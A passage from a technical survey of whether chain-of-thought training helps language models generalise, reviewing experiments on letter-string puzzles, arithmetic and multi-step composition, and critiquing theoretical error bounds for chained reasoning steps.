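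Zhao and colleagues added F3, which reverses the string, to rule out lucky answers of this kind. The order of F2 and F3 matters, and a model trained on F2 F3 got no steps or answers right on F3 F2. After training on three of the four combinations of F2 and F3, models gave the right answer to the fourth in 9 to 10% of cases. Picking the wrong second operation would still give the right answer about 4% of the time, so there may have been slight transfer.

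### New letters, lengths and formats

Accuracy also fell from 100% to zero when the test strings contained new letters, or familiar letters in a new order. One model, trained on strings of the letters A to M, had to apply F2 and then F1 to NNNQ. Its first step gave AACE instead of NNQN. To apply F1 to new letters, a model needs entries in its letter table that training may not have supplied. F2 would work on any letters if the model had learned it as a general rule, but models also learn not to output tokens that are absent from the training data. Familiar letters in a new order are a fairer test because only the order is new.

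Models trained on four-letter strings got no answers right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. On "IGLLQ F1 F2", one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. The fifth letter is in a position that always held an operation symbol in training. Four-letter examples also don't show whether F2 moves the first letter to the end or to fourth place. Padding the training examples to a fixed length did not help, but packing several into one window did. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of text lengths, though the model would also have seen letters at more positions.

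The number of steps mattered just as much. Llama and Qwen, fine-tuned on two-step problems, scored 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.26% on three-step ones. Given "AABD F1", a model trained on F1 F1 wrote NOAZNNOQ and then AABD. The correct answer, NNOQ, is at the end of its first step, but the model then applied F1 again.

To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. With 5% of tokens changed, Llama scored 32.3% and Qwen 10.0%. With 30% changed, they scored 1.1% and 0.2%. Some of these changes alter the problem itself. A deleted letter can't be recovered, and deleting F2 from "F1 F2" leaves a valid question with a different answer. Insertions did the most damage even though an inserted noise token leaves all the information in place, so the models are also sensitive to layout.

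### A few examples of the new kind

The failures on new operations and combinations were generally repaired by fine-tuning on examples of them equal to about 0.015% of the data. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples.

Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But 70 examples don't include the answers for the other 450,000 or so strings. The model must have learned a rule that applies to all of them, or already had one and needed the examples only to learn when to use it.

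Failures on new arrangements of letters were harder to fix with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked quickly when the new strings were close to the training strings, but had little effect when they differed by three edits. At that distance, step accuracy and answer accuracy also rose at different times, so the model could learn one without the other.

### The argument that steps reproduce training patterns

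The argument of Zhao and colleagues has roughly these premises:

- A model trained on written steps learns to produce steps like those in its training data.
- Its possible error on new problems grows with the distance between the training and test distributions.
- In the experiments, accuracy falls as the operations, lengths or formats move away from those in training.
- Right steps can come with wrong answers and wrong steps with right answers, so the model isn't deriving one from the other.
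- Fine-tuning repairs only the kind of problem it covers.
- Models of different sizes and designs fail in the same way.

The first premise is true, but it is also true of a model that has learned the correct rule. The second rests on a bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss on one problem, Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Δ ranges from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 whenever training and test share no problems, as with a new combination. The bound is then at least 2B, and because the loss can never exceed B, the bound is consistent with anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure.

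Distance alone can't explain the failures either, because Δ is also 1 for the OOD questions of Yao and colleagues, which their CoT-trained model answered almost perfectly. Success depends on whether the model learned a rule that also works on OOD questions, which Δ does not measure.

The separation of steps and answers is better evidence. It shows that these models had not learned to read each operation symbol and apply it to the current string. It doesn't rule out teaching this through training on steps, because simpler habits worked equally well on the training data. The same problem weakens the evidence from different model sizes, since a larger model trained on the same examples can learn the same habits.

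### Objections, and results with more variety

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that the puzzles require computation rather than reasoning. Solving them means following a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and change course. Goedecke adds that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent reasoning models, and that people also reason badly outside their own field.

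The objection about size is somewhat weaker now, because the version that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026 covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. The objection about computation limits what the puzzles can show, but the failures still matter, because a model that can't reliably follow a fixed procedure will also struggle with reasoning that includes one. The comparison with people is untested, because nobody has given them the same training examples.

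More variety in training seems to make a larger difference. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on operations similar to F1 and F2, which replaced or rearranged the symbols in a string of six. In one version, a chain had five positions, each with four operations of its own plus the option of no change, giving 3,125 possible chains. Models trained on a small random selection of chains generalised to many of the others, and did better when they wrote out the intermediate strings. However, if each operation had always occurred in the same position during training, the models failed on some other orders, a weakness they share with the models trained only on F1 F2.

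Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, estimate how many training tasks are enough. If each of T steps offers a choice of D operations, there are Dᵀ possible tasks. They prove that an idealised learner can master all of them from about D × ln(100DT) randomly chosen ones, given enough examples of each. With five operations and five steps, that is about 40 of the 3,125 tasks. With two operations and two steps, the formula gives 12, which is more than the four tasks that exist.

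Real transformers don't have to follow this formula, but it shows that a system of four combinations can reveal little about learning to combine. Abedsoltan and colleagues also show that a model trained on nearly all the tasks can still fail to generalise if the training tasks are badly chosen. Leaving out only F2 F2 may be such a bad choice, because every training example that starts with F2 then has F1 second.

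In the experiments, each task was to compute the parity of two secret bits out of 10, which gives 45 possible tasks. The models had to infer the task from examples in the prompt. Without written steps, they did only slightly better than chance on tasks held out of training, but with steps they became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew.

The closest comparison with the letter puzzles is the five-operation symbol task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. When reversal appeared only in single-step training examples, Qwen3-4B still solved 87.1% of nine-step problems with written steps, and 5.5% without them. When duplication was limited in the same way, it solved 66.7% and 3.4%, respectively.

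After training on three-step problems, Qwen3-4B solved 95.7% of five-step problems and 79.3% of nine-step ones. After training on single steps alone, it solved 91.8% of three-step problems but only 22.3% of nine-step ones.

The format of the steps matters too. Removing the current input and the list of remaining operations from each step lowered average accuracy on seven-step problems from 85.4% to 67.6%. This doesn't explain the failures in DataAlchemy, where the model also writes the current string and the remaining operations. The larger variety of operations is a more likely reason. Duplicating and removing symbols also changes the length of the string, so Qwen3-4B could not rely on a fixed length.

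### Longer sums and the change of layout

Training on varied operations isn't enough if the layout never changes. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. Adding one column means combining two digits and a possible carry, which gives 200 cases. The training data contained all of them, and so covered every local rule that longer sums require.

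The model got 92.0% of sums right in the training layout. When the same sums had extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Changing how the model represents positions, such as by linking digits with the same place value, barely affected the share of fully correct answers. Training on both layouts raised that share to 44.3% but lowered accuracy in the original layout to 58.9%.

Genuine three-digit sums remained almost entirely wrong, and Shintani found three more problems by repairing them one at a time:

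- In the training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and only records a carry. The model continued to treat it that way. Examples aimed at this error made the model prefer the true digit, while the same amount of ordinary extra data did not. Even so, only 2.5 to 4.5% of answers were fully correct.
- After that repair, the model often got the upper digits right and the lower ones wrong. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31 to 42% for a control with equally many examples.
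- Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit, which tended to be too low without a carry into the hundreds and too high with one. In a two-layer model, further examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66.4% to 82.2%.

The order of these stages may depend partly on the order of the repairs. But only the layout had changed when the first failure occurred, so a missing rule or a harder sum can't have caused it. The five-letter strings in DataAlchemy put familiar symbols in unfamiliar positions, which caused a similar problem.

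Shintani's model wrote no intermediate steps, so the experiment doesn't test CoT training directly. The model also had to write the leading digit first, which can depend on carries from every column to its right. Working from the units column and writing down each carry would remove this difficulty, but the model would still have to find the right digits in an unfamiliar layout.

### What the small models show about large ones

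The small models show that correct written steps are not enough for generalisation, but they don't set a limit on what larger models can learn from other data. Zhao and colleagues also tested larger models by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, but this took 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of a narrow task. The results may reflect what the fine-tuning did to the models more than what they could do before it. Zhao and colleagues report that the models gave random answers before fine-tuning, which is expected because nobody had told them what F1 and F2 mean. Defining the operations in the prompt would be a better test of pretrained ability.

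Frontier models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which the DataAlchemy experiments leave out. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with a language model that could already apply a set of string functions. Reinforcement learning enabled it to combine them in new ways, including in longer chains than it was trained on, but next-token training on the same data did not. The reinforcement learning had to include combinations, and in an accompanying post they report that training on single functions improved only those functions.

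Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found much the same with 24 string functions. They first fine-tuned a model on written solutions to three-step problems, then tested it on new four-step combinations:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written solutions only | 4.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

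The low score after fine-tuning alone supports a narrower version of Zhao and colleagues' claim: imitating written solutions can be a poor way to learn to combine skills. In another experiment by Kong and colleagues, a fine-tuned model solved 83% of three-step combinations it had seen and 22% of new ones. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 98% and 55%.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a similar gain from rewarding only final answers. After this training, a transformer solved new problems that it had rarely solved before training, even when it was given many more attempts then.

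Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it helped a model with problems of three to five parts only if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed on problems that required combining two of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested no frontier model, and they acknowledge that the distance between training and test data is hard to measure when the training data are secret. Greenblatt's questions about unusual combinations of real facts offer a rough check. Gemini 3 Pro answered most of the two-hop questions correctly without visible reasoning, and a model that could only reproduce solutions from its training data should have done much worse. It was less accurate on three-hop questions, so combining familiar facts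 was still far from reliable when the model could not write down the steps.

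## Error bounds for chaining learned steps

The bound that Zhao and colleagues used compares whole problems, so it treats every new combination alike. Other theorists compare individual steps and ask how accurate the final answer must be if the model has learned each one.

Their results concern risk, the average loss (or penalty) of a model on questions from some distribution. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the error rate. The empirical risk is the average loss on the training examples, and the generalisation error is the risk on test questions minus the empirical risk.

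### A bound from the distance between training and test data

Yao and colleagues measure how far the test data are from the training data with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

Here P is the test distribution, Q is the training distribution, and the sum runs over all outcomes y. Suppose 90% of training answers are "Europe" and 10% are "Asia", while test answers are split evenly between the two. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same, and infinite if the test includes an outcome that has zero probability in training.

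Their Theorem 1 assumes that a share α of the test data is OOD and that this part has no overlap with the rest. With N training examples, the bound is

error ≤ √( (2R²/N) × [(1 − α) D(ID) + α D(OOD)] )

D(ID) and D(OOD) are the divergences of the two parts of the test data from the training data. R limits how widely the loss can vary, and for a loss between 0 and 1 it can be 1/2. Yao and colleagues take D(ID) to be zero after enough training, because ID questions follow patterns that the model has seen. That leaves the OOD part, which Theorem 2 splits in two:

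error² ≤ (2R²α/N) × [D(steps) + D(answers given steps)]

The split holds because the probability that a solution contains certain steps and a certain answer equals the probability of the steps times the probability of the answer given those steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence for steps and answers together is exactly the sum of the two terms in the brackets. Ignoring the steps and comparing only the answers can't increase the divergence, so this sum is an upper bound on the divergence for answers alone.

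For the Lima question, the first term is about writing "Peru" and the second is about getting from "Peru" to "Andes". Yao and colleagues match these terms to the two stages of their circuit.

### Testing the two theorems

Splitting the divergence makes the bound larger or leaves it unchanged, so Theorem 2's error bound for a step-trained model is never smaller than Theorem 1's bound for an answer-only model with the same data. Yao and colleagues argue that answer-only models do worse because they never learn the distribution of the steps. This is plausible, but the divergences don't capture what a model learns because they compare only data.

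For the same reason, D(ID) can't fall to zero during training. If it is zero, it is zero from the start, and Theorem 1 then rules out any gap between training and ID test performance. But the answer-only model of Wang and colleagues had such a gap for a long time before it grokked. Bounds of this type usually contain a term for how closely the model has fitted its training examples, and Theorem 1 has none.

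The factor 1/N is also doubtful. It enters the proof because an average over N losses varies less than a single loss, which replaces R² with R²/N. But the divergence must then be measured between distributions over whole samples of N examples. If the examples are independent, their divergences add up to N × D, so the two Ns cancel and the bound becomes √(2R²D), which doesn't shrink with more data.

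The Europe example confirms this. A model that always answers "Europe" is wrong on 10% of training questions and 50% of test questions, and more training data of the same kind does not reduce this gap of 0.4. With R = 1/2, D = 0.51 and only OOD test questions, Theorem 1 bounds the gap at 0.05 for N = 100. Without the factor 1/N, the bound is 0.51, which is consistent with the true gap.

Another problem is that D(OOD) is infinite under the theorem's own assumptions. If D(ID) is zero, the training data have the same distribution as the ID test data, which share nothing with the OOD data. Every OOD pattern then has zero probability in training, and the bound allows any error. Comparing only the answers to a given question doesn't avoid this, because the training data contain no answer to the full Lima question. If we supply the correct answer, the divergence becomes zero with or without written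 steps.

The split is still a useful guide to what the training data must cover. The model has practised both lookups in the Lima question separately, which is enough if it writes "Peru" in between but not if it has to answer directly. Either part can also fail on its own, as in the intersection task, where models wrote the lists correctly and then named the wrong entity.

Yao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to length. Training on long chains prepares a model for shorter ones that match their beginnings, but training on short chains may leave out something longer chains require. This fits the model's failure on three-hop questions, since its training had never required it to select among several remaining relations. The reasoning assumes that information a step doesn't need has no effect on the model's output. The circuit evidence supports this for the two-hop model, but such information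 did affect the models trained on expressions with planted shortcuts.

### The theorem on training noise

Theorem 3 covers wrong outputs in the training data (wrong examples in a prompt need a separate guarantee). If random outputs replace a share ξ of the correct ones, then

error ≤ √( (2R²/N) × [(1 − ξ) D(test‖clean) + ξ D(test‖noise)] )

This follows because the divergence from a mixture of two distributions is at most the weighted average of the divergences from each. Yao and colleagues conclude that more noise raises the bound.

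The doubtful 1/N carries over to the theorem, and the weighted average can be far higher than the actual divergence. Suppose the clean data match the test exactly and the noise is spread evenly over 2,000 entities. With 20% noise, the weighted average is 0.2 × ln 2,000, or about 1.52, while the actual divergence is about 0.22.

More importantly, the bound depends on how many outputs are wrong, not on which ones. Wrong bridge entities and wrong answers therefore count equally, although the wrong bridge entities did far more harm. The voting argument also showed that the error need not rise when its upper bound does.

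### One predictor applied many times

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, from November 2026, follows errors along the chain instead of comparing whole distributions. A solution has T steps of k tokens each, and the last step is the answer. Before each step, the model reads the current state, which is the question and the steps so far, up to a fixed length. It then writes the step one token at a time, always choosing the most probable token. Each training example is a single step from a correct state, and the data need not include a complete solution.

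The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Probabilities below a small threshold count as equal to the threshold, so the loss has a maximum, B. The loss on a step is the average over its k tokens, and R₁ to R_T are the risks of the T steps, measured on correct states. The theorem is

final risk ≤ (B × k / ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The proof has four parts:

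- If the model writes a wrong token, that token was at least as probable as the correct one. The correct token therefore had a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss on it was at least ln 2. Averaged over k tokens, a step that contains an error has a loss of at least (ln 2)/k.
- Step i can therefore go wrong on at most a share kRᵢ/ln 2 of correct states, because otherwise its average loss would exceed Rᵢ.
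- If anything goes wrong, some step must be the first to go wrong. Until then, the model's text is identical to the correct solution, so the first error always happens on a correct state, where the limit applies.
- Adding up the limits for all the steps gives a limit on the chance of any error. After an error the final loss is at most B, and without one it is just the loss on the last step.

The proof needs no assumption about how the model reacts to small mistakes, because the text before the first error is exactly right.

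For ten steps of one token each, with a risk of 0.01 per step and B = ln 10 (about 2.30), the bound is (2.30/0.69) × 0.1, or about 0.33, on a scale that goes up to 2.30. The second part of the proof gives a result that is easier to interpret. Each step goes wrong at most 1.4% of the time, so the whole solution is right at least 85% of the time. The guarantee weakens quickly as steps get longer. With seven tokens per step and the same average loss, the limit on errors exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

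The researchers extend the argument from steps to tokens. The first wrong token always follows correct text, and under teacher forcing the model also predicts each token from correct text. The ordinary training loss can therefore bound the errors a model makes when it reads its own output. This is consistent with the path-finding failures reported by Bachmann and Nagarajan. On graphs with two arms, their models never learned to predict the first node, so the loss on that node stayed around ln 2, which is too high for the bound to guarantee anything.

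### How many examples the steps need

In practice we know only the average loss on the training examples, not the true risk of each step. With n independent examples of each step, the two totals differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

2T × C + 3B √(2T ln(4/δ)/n)

C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available predictors can match random labels on the training examples. For a fixed class of models, both terms are of order √(T/n).

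The square root of T appears because chance errors in the T estimates partly cancel. Suppose there are 16 steps and 10,000 examples of each, so that each estimate is off by about 0.01. If all the errors had the same sign, the total would be off by 0.16, but independent errors typically add up to only 0.04. The proof can use this cancellation because one predictor handles all the steps, so the examples form a single large sample. The estimation error grows with the square root of T when n, the number of examples per step, is fixed. If the total number of examples is fixed instead, longer chains leave fewer examples for each step, and the error grows in proportion to T.

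The formula is useful for showing how errors scale, but not for predicting accuracy. With ten steps, 500 examples of each, B = ln 10 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 2.9, which is more than the largest possible loss. The first term grows with the number of trainable parameters, so the total is even larger for a language model.

### Whether the bounds could be better

The researchers construct a task in which the risks add up. Each step goes wrong independently with probability p, and an error leaves a mark in the text that makes all later outputs wrong. With p = 0.01 and ten steps, the final answer is wrong 9.6% of the time, close to the sum of 10%. Any general bound must therefore add the risks, although the factor in front of the sum might be improved. In many other tasks, an error doesn't always make the final answer wrong. In a running parity, a second error cancels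 the first, and a reasoning model may correct an earlier mistake.

A second construction shows that the √(T/n) term can also be unavoidable when T ≤ n. The learner chooses between two poor predictors of a running parity, one that always assumes the next bit is 0 and one that always assumes it is 1. One of them is slightly better at each step, and the bits are correlated so that this advantage is T times as large in the final answer. If the advantage per step is about 1/√(nT), the learner can't reliably tell which predictor is better, and choosing the wrong one increases the final error by about √(T/n).

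However, both predictors have a loss of about 0.84 per step, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each bit a probability of one half. When at least one available predictor gets every step right, the error can fall faster as data are added.

### When the steps are unfamiliar or incomplete

The theorem treats the whole problem as new but assumes that each step looks like the training steps. If the steps differ, the bound gains an extra term for each one. This term is the largest difference, across all predictors in the class, between risk on the training states and risk on the states in the new problem. For a flexible model it can be close to the maximum loss, because some predictor will usually do well on the training states and badly on the new ones. Corrupted training steps are another such shift, but Qwen3-4B tolerated them well in the noise test.

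Whether a step is familiar depends on the whole state, including the question. In the letter puzzles, the model was trained on the step it got wrong, but only after a different question, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the held-out combination.

Each state must also contain everything the next step needs. If it contained only the string NCCY, the next step could be CCYN or APPL, depending on which operation was left, and no predictor could reliably choose between them. The researchers tested this with the shortened steps described earlier, which leave out the current input and the list of remaining operations. Average accuracy fell sharply on seven-step problems, but only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 91.6% to 89.3% on five-step ones.

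This supports keeping track of the state, but it doesn't quite test the assumption. The question, which lists all the operations, presumably stayed in the model's context, so the information was still available but harder to find. That would explain why performance dropped so little on short problems. The seven-step results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for one of the five operations.

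### Step errors in Atom-Task

Atom-Task is the researchers' name for the symbol task with five operations on which they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Its accuracies offer a check on how errors add up. If every step failed independently at the same rate, accuracy on a T-step problem would be (1 − rate)ᵀ, and we could work backwards from accuracy to the rate. The results for models trained with written steps imply these error rates per step:

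| Training problems | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2.8% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| Three steps | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Three and five steps | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The error rate per step rises with problem length in every row. At a constant rate of 0.2%, a model would solve 98% of nine-step problems, but the model trained on three-step problems solved 79.3%. The steps in longer problems must be harder or less like those in training. At the start of a nine-step problem, the input contains a longer list of operations than any in the training data, and repeated duplication can produce very long strings. The step distribution therefore shifts in this experiment, so only the version of the theorem with the extra term applies.

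More data reduced the error faster than the bound requires. The full three-step dataset has about 1,670 solutions. With a tenth of them, accuracy was 91.9% on three-step problems and 58.7% on seven-step problems. With all of them, it was 99.3% and 88.9%. The error fell by a factor of 12 on the three-step problems and 3.7 on the seven-step problems. An error proportional to 1/√n would have fallen by a factor of 3.2.

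These accuracies come from prompts with one worked example. Without the example, seven-step accuracy was 82.5% instead of 88.9%.

The answer-only model, trained on three-step problems without the intermediate steps, solved 75.9% of new three-step problems but only 5.1% of nine-step ones. It had evidently learned something about the operations but couldn't apply it to longer chains.

### School maths with selected training data

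The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 MetaMathQA problems and tested them on GSM8K. To create a shift, they selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Random problems, answers only | 8.2% | 19.4% |
| Random problems, with steps | 39.1% | 79.2% |
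| Different topics, with steps | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different number of steps, with steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Different answer sizes, with steps | 38.7% | 79.1% |

The selected problems worked almost as well as random ones. But because MetaMathQA draws heavily on GSM8K, the selection can create only a limited shift. The measure of topic, for example, counts keywords that are not among the 20 most common in GSM8K, and rewording a problem can change its keywords without changing the mathematics. The researchers describe the shift as being within the same family of problems. They also didn't measure the risk of individual steps, so the experiment doesn't test the bound directly.

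### How much the written steps reveal

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) instead analyses how many examples it takes to rule out every wrong rule. It relies on the fact that two rules may nearly always give the same answers but reach them by different steps. Suppose a wrong rule gives a wrong answer to only 1% of questions but writes different steps for half of them. For the chance that it fits all the training data to fall to one in a thousand, we need about 690 examples with answers only, but 10 with written steps.

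They define the CoT information at error level ε as

I(ε) = the smallest value of −ln P(same steps and same answer)

where P is the probability that a rule agrees with the correct one on a random question, and the minimum is over all rules whose answers are wrong more often than ε. A bad rule survives m training examples with probability at most e^(−m × I(ε)). If there are H possible rules, then (ln H + ln(1/δ))/I(ε) examples are enough to eliminate all the bad ones with probability 1 − δ. With answers only, the usual formula has ε in place of I(ε). Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, written steps can't increase the number of examples needed, as long as one of the available rules is correct. Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds which show that the dependence on I(ε) is essentially unavoidable.

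In one simulation, the rules were finite automata, simple machines that change state after each symbol they read. The written steps were the states, and the answer was whether the machine ended in a particular state. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that steps would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and the observed factor was between 100 and 1,000. Showing only the first few states gave most of the benefit. In a second simulation with a different kind of rule, the predicted factor was 6 and the observed factor was about 5. The learner in these simulations picks at random among all the rules that fit the data, so the results don't show what a transformer would learn by gradient descent.

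Written steps can harm learning when none of the available rules can reproduce them. A learner that tries to match both steps and answers may then be unable to distinguish a rule that gives perfect answers from one that gives bad answers.

For OOD questions, Altabaa and colleagues measure agreement on the training distribution and wrong answers on the test distribution. The CoT information is then zero when some available rule fits every possible training example, including the steps, but gives wrong answers on the test distribution. No amount of data from the training distribution can rule out such a rule. Examples are "After an initial F2, apply F1" in the letter puzzles and the planted shortcuts in the expression task. This explains those failures more clearly than the distance between distributions does, because it identifies the wrong rules that the training data cannot rule out.

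For suitably connected automata, long enough training strings exclude every wrong rule, so the guarantee covers test strings of any length. The restriction to automata is essential because a transformer with learned position embeddings can also represent rules that behave differently at positions beyond those in training.

### Covering every option at every step

Abedsoltan and colleagues' result that about D × ln(100DT) random training tasks can be enough for all Dᵀ combinations rests on a similar idea of coverage. Each of the T steps has D options. A random task includes a given option at a given step with probability 1/D, so n tasks all miss it with probability at most e^(−n/D). With n = D × ln(100DT), this bound is 1/(100DT). There are DT options across all the steps, so the chance that the training tasks miss any of them is at most 1%.

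The idealised learner knows that tasks consist of separate steps and has unlimited examples of each training task, so it needs to see each option only once. At test time, it infers from worked examples which option the new task uses at each step. This works only if any two options produce noticeably different outputs, whatever came before them.

The letter puzzles show how much that prior knowledge matters. The idealised learner would solve the held-out F2 F2, but the transformers failed because nothing made them treat the second operation as independent of the first.

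### When continued reasoning becomes unstable

A model may also have to continue for longer than any solution in its training data. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse this for linear regression, where the task is to find a set of weights from noisy examples. The teacher's written steps are the first K updates of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model, a single attention layer with one trainable matrix, learns to predict each set of weights from the previous one. At test time it applies its learned update repeatedly.

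Success depends on two ratios: α, the number of examples in each problem divided by the number of weights, and φ = τ(K − 1), where τ is the number of training problems divided by the number of weights. The first step doesn't count because it starts with all weights at zero and so gives no information about the trainable matrix. In the limit of very large problems, the model reproduces gradient descent exactly, even beyond K steps, if φ is greater than both 1 and 1/α. Longer solutions can therefore make up for fewer problems. With 96 weights and at least as many examples per problem, meeting this condition takes just over 96 training problems with two steps each, or just over 24 with five.

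If α is above 1 but φ is below 1, the model learns to correct its weights only in some directions. In the others, it adds the same adjustment at every step, even after the estimate passes the right value. For example, if the right value is 1 and each step adds 0.15, the estimate passes 1 at the seventh step and reaches 3 at the twentieth. The squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Takanami and Pehlevan call this error accumulation.

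With fewer examples than weights, the model can fail in a worse way, where each step multiplies the existing error and the total grows exponentially. In this case, training for more steps can at first make long runs worse, before training for even more makes them stable. In another regime, the model doesn't match gradient descent but its error stays bounded.

The bound for chained steps doesn't distinguish between these failures, because it caps the loss at B and counts everything after the first error as lost. It also uses the risk of each step on correct states. A model can do well on the first K steps and still diverge later, once its own updates produce states unlike any in training. Experiments with softmax attention, which language models use, showed the same qualitative behaviour.

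## A guarantee for noisy worked examples in the prompt

Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) study errors in a prompt's worked examples, which the results on training noise don't cover. In *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference*, they prove that a very small transformer trained on correct examples can still get every step right when its prompt contains flawed ones, even if those examples use patterns absent from its training. They also prove that examples showing only inputs and answers can lead the same model to wrong answers, however many there are.

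### A model that looks up each step

A task in this set-up is a chain of K functions, each of which turns one pattern, a vector representing an item such as "Lima", into another. The prompt contains several worked examples of one task, followed by a query. Each step fills one column with its input and output, so "Lima, Peru, Andes" becomes two columns, (Lima, Peru) and (Peru, Andes). The query begins as (Lima, blank). Every column also includes a vector for its step number.

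The transformer has one layer, one attention head and no feedforward network. The head assigns a weight to every earlier column and takes the weighted average of their outputs. The model writes the pattern nearest to this average as the current step, then uses it as the input to the next step. Training adjusts only the matrix that sets the weights. The value matrix, which determines what the head copies, stays fixed.

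The training examples are all correct and use M patterns, which are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The test tasks use a different set of at most M patterns, also at right angles to each other. Each test pattern must partly lie in the span of the training patterns, which is the set of all sums of their multiples.

### Distorted items and wrong steps

The query is always clean, but the test examples can contain distorted items and wrong steps. A distortion shifts an item's vector by at most √2/2, half the distance between two patterns, in a direction perpendicular to every test pattern. This kind of noise is easy to handle because a perpendicular shift in the average adds the same amount to its squared distance from every test pattern, so the nearest pattern stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover a distortion that makes "Peru" look a little like "Chile", which would be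 harder to handle. The proof also requires the distortion to be perpendicular to the training patterns, which doesn't follow from the stated conditions.

A wrong step replaces the output with another item, such as Chile for Peru, and the rest of the example continues from there. Three quantities describe how bad the examples are:

- α′ is the share of examples that start from the same pattern as the query.
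- τ is the probability that an example follows the correct path through all K steps, taken for the starting pattern where this is least likely.
- ρ is the smallest lead of the correct output over its rivals at any step. If the correct output has probability p, no other output has a probability above (1 − ρ)p.

Since ρ must be positive, the correct output has to be the likeliest one at every step and from every input.

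### Two phases of training

Theorem 1 covers test prompts like those in training. Let α be the share of training examples whose input matches the query's, η the step size of gradient descent, and ε the target loss. Each training prompt then needs a number of examples of order 1/α, and the number of updates must be at least of order

K³ log(K/ε) / (ηα²) + MK(1/α + 1/ε) / η

The two terms correspond to two phases. In the first, the head learns to ignore columns with a different step number, so when it predicts the query's second step, nearly all its attention goes to second steps in the examples. In the second, it narrows its attention to columns whose input also matches. After writing "Peru", it attends to second steps that start from Peru and copies their most common output.

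The theorem excludes values of α very close to 1. If nearly every example started from the query's pattern, the model could identify the right columns from the step number alone and might never learn to compare patterns.

### The right path and the wrong majority

Li and colleagues illustrate the value of written steps with a task that has two steps and two patterns. The correct first step leaves the pattern unchanged, and the correct second step swaps it for the other, so a query with pattern 1 should go 1 → 1 → 2. The examples contain errors. In the first step, they give the correct output with probability 0.6. In the second, they do so with probability 0.6 from pattern 1 and 0.8 from pattern 2. Examples that start at pattern 1 can therefore take four paths:

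| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 2 (correct) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 1 → 1 → 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| 1 → 2 → 2 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |

The correct path is the most likely of the four, but the two paths that end at pattern 1 have a combined probability of 56%. A model given only inputs and answers will therefore learn that pattern 1 leads to pattern 1. For pattern 2, 64% of the examples end at pattern 1, which is correct. The model answers "1" to both queries and gets the one for pattern 1 wrong.

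When the steps are written out, the model picks the most common result at each step separately. Of the first steps that start from pattern 1, 60% lead to pattern 1, so it writes 1. Of the second steps that start from pattern 1, 60% lead to pattern 2, so it writes 2. An example with a wrong first step can still help with the second. In 1 → 2 → 1, the first step is wrong, but the second correctly shows that pattern 2 becomes pattern 1.

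From pattern 2, the correct path has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so τ is the smaller value, 0.36. The closest vote is 0.6 against 0.4, which gives ρ = 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3.

### How many examples the votes need

Theorem 2 states that the model gets all K steps right if the number of examples in the test prompt is at least of order

(α′τρ)⁻² log M

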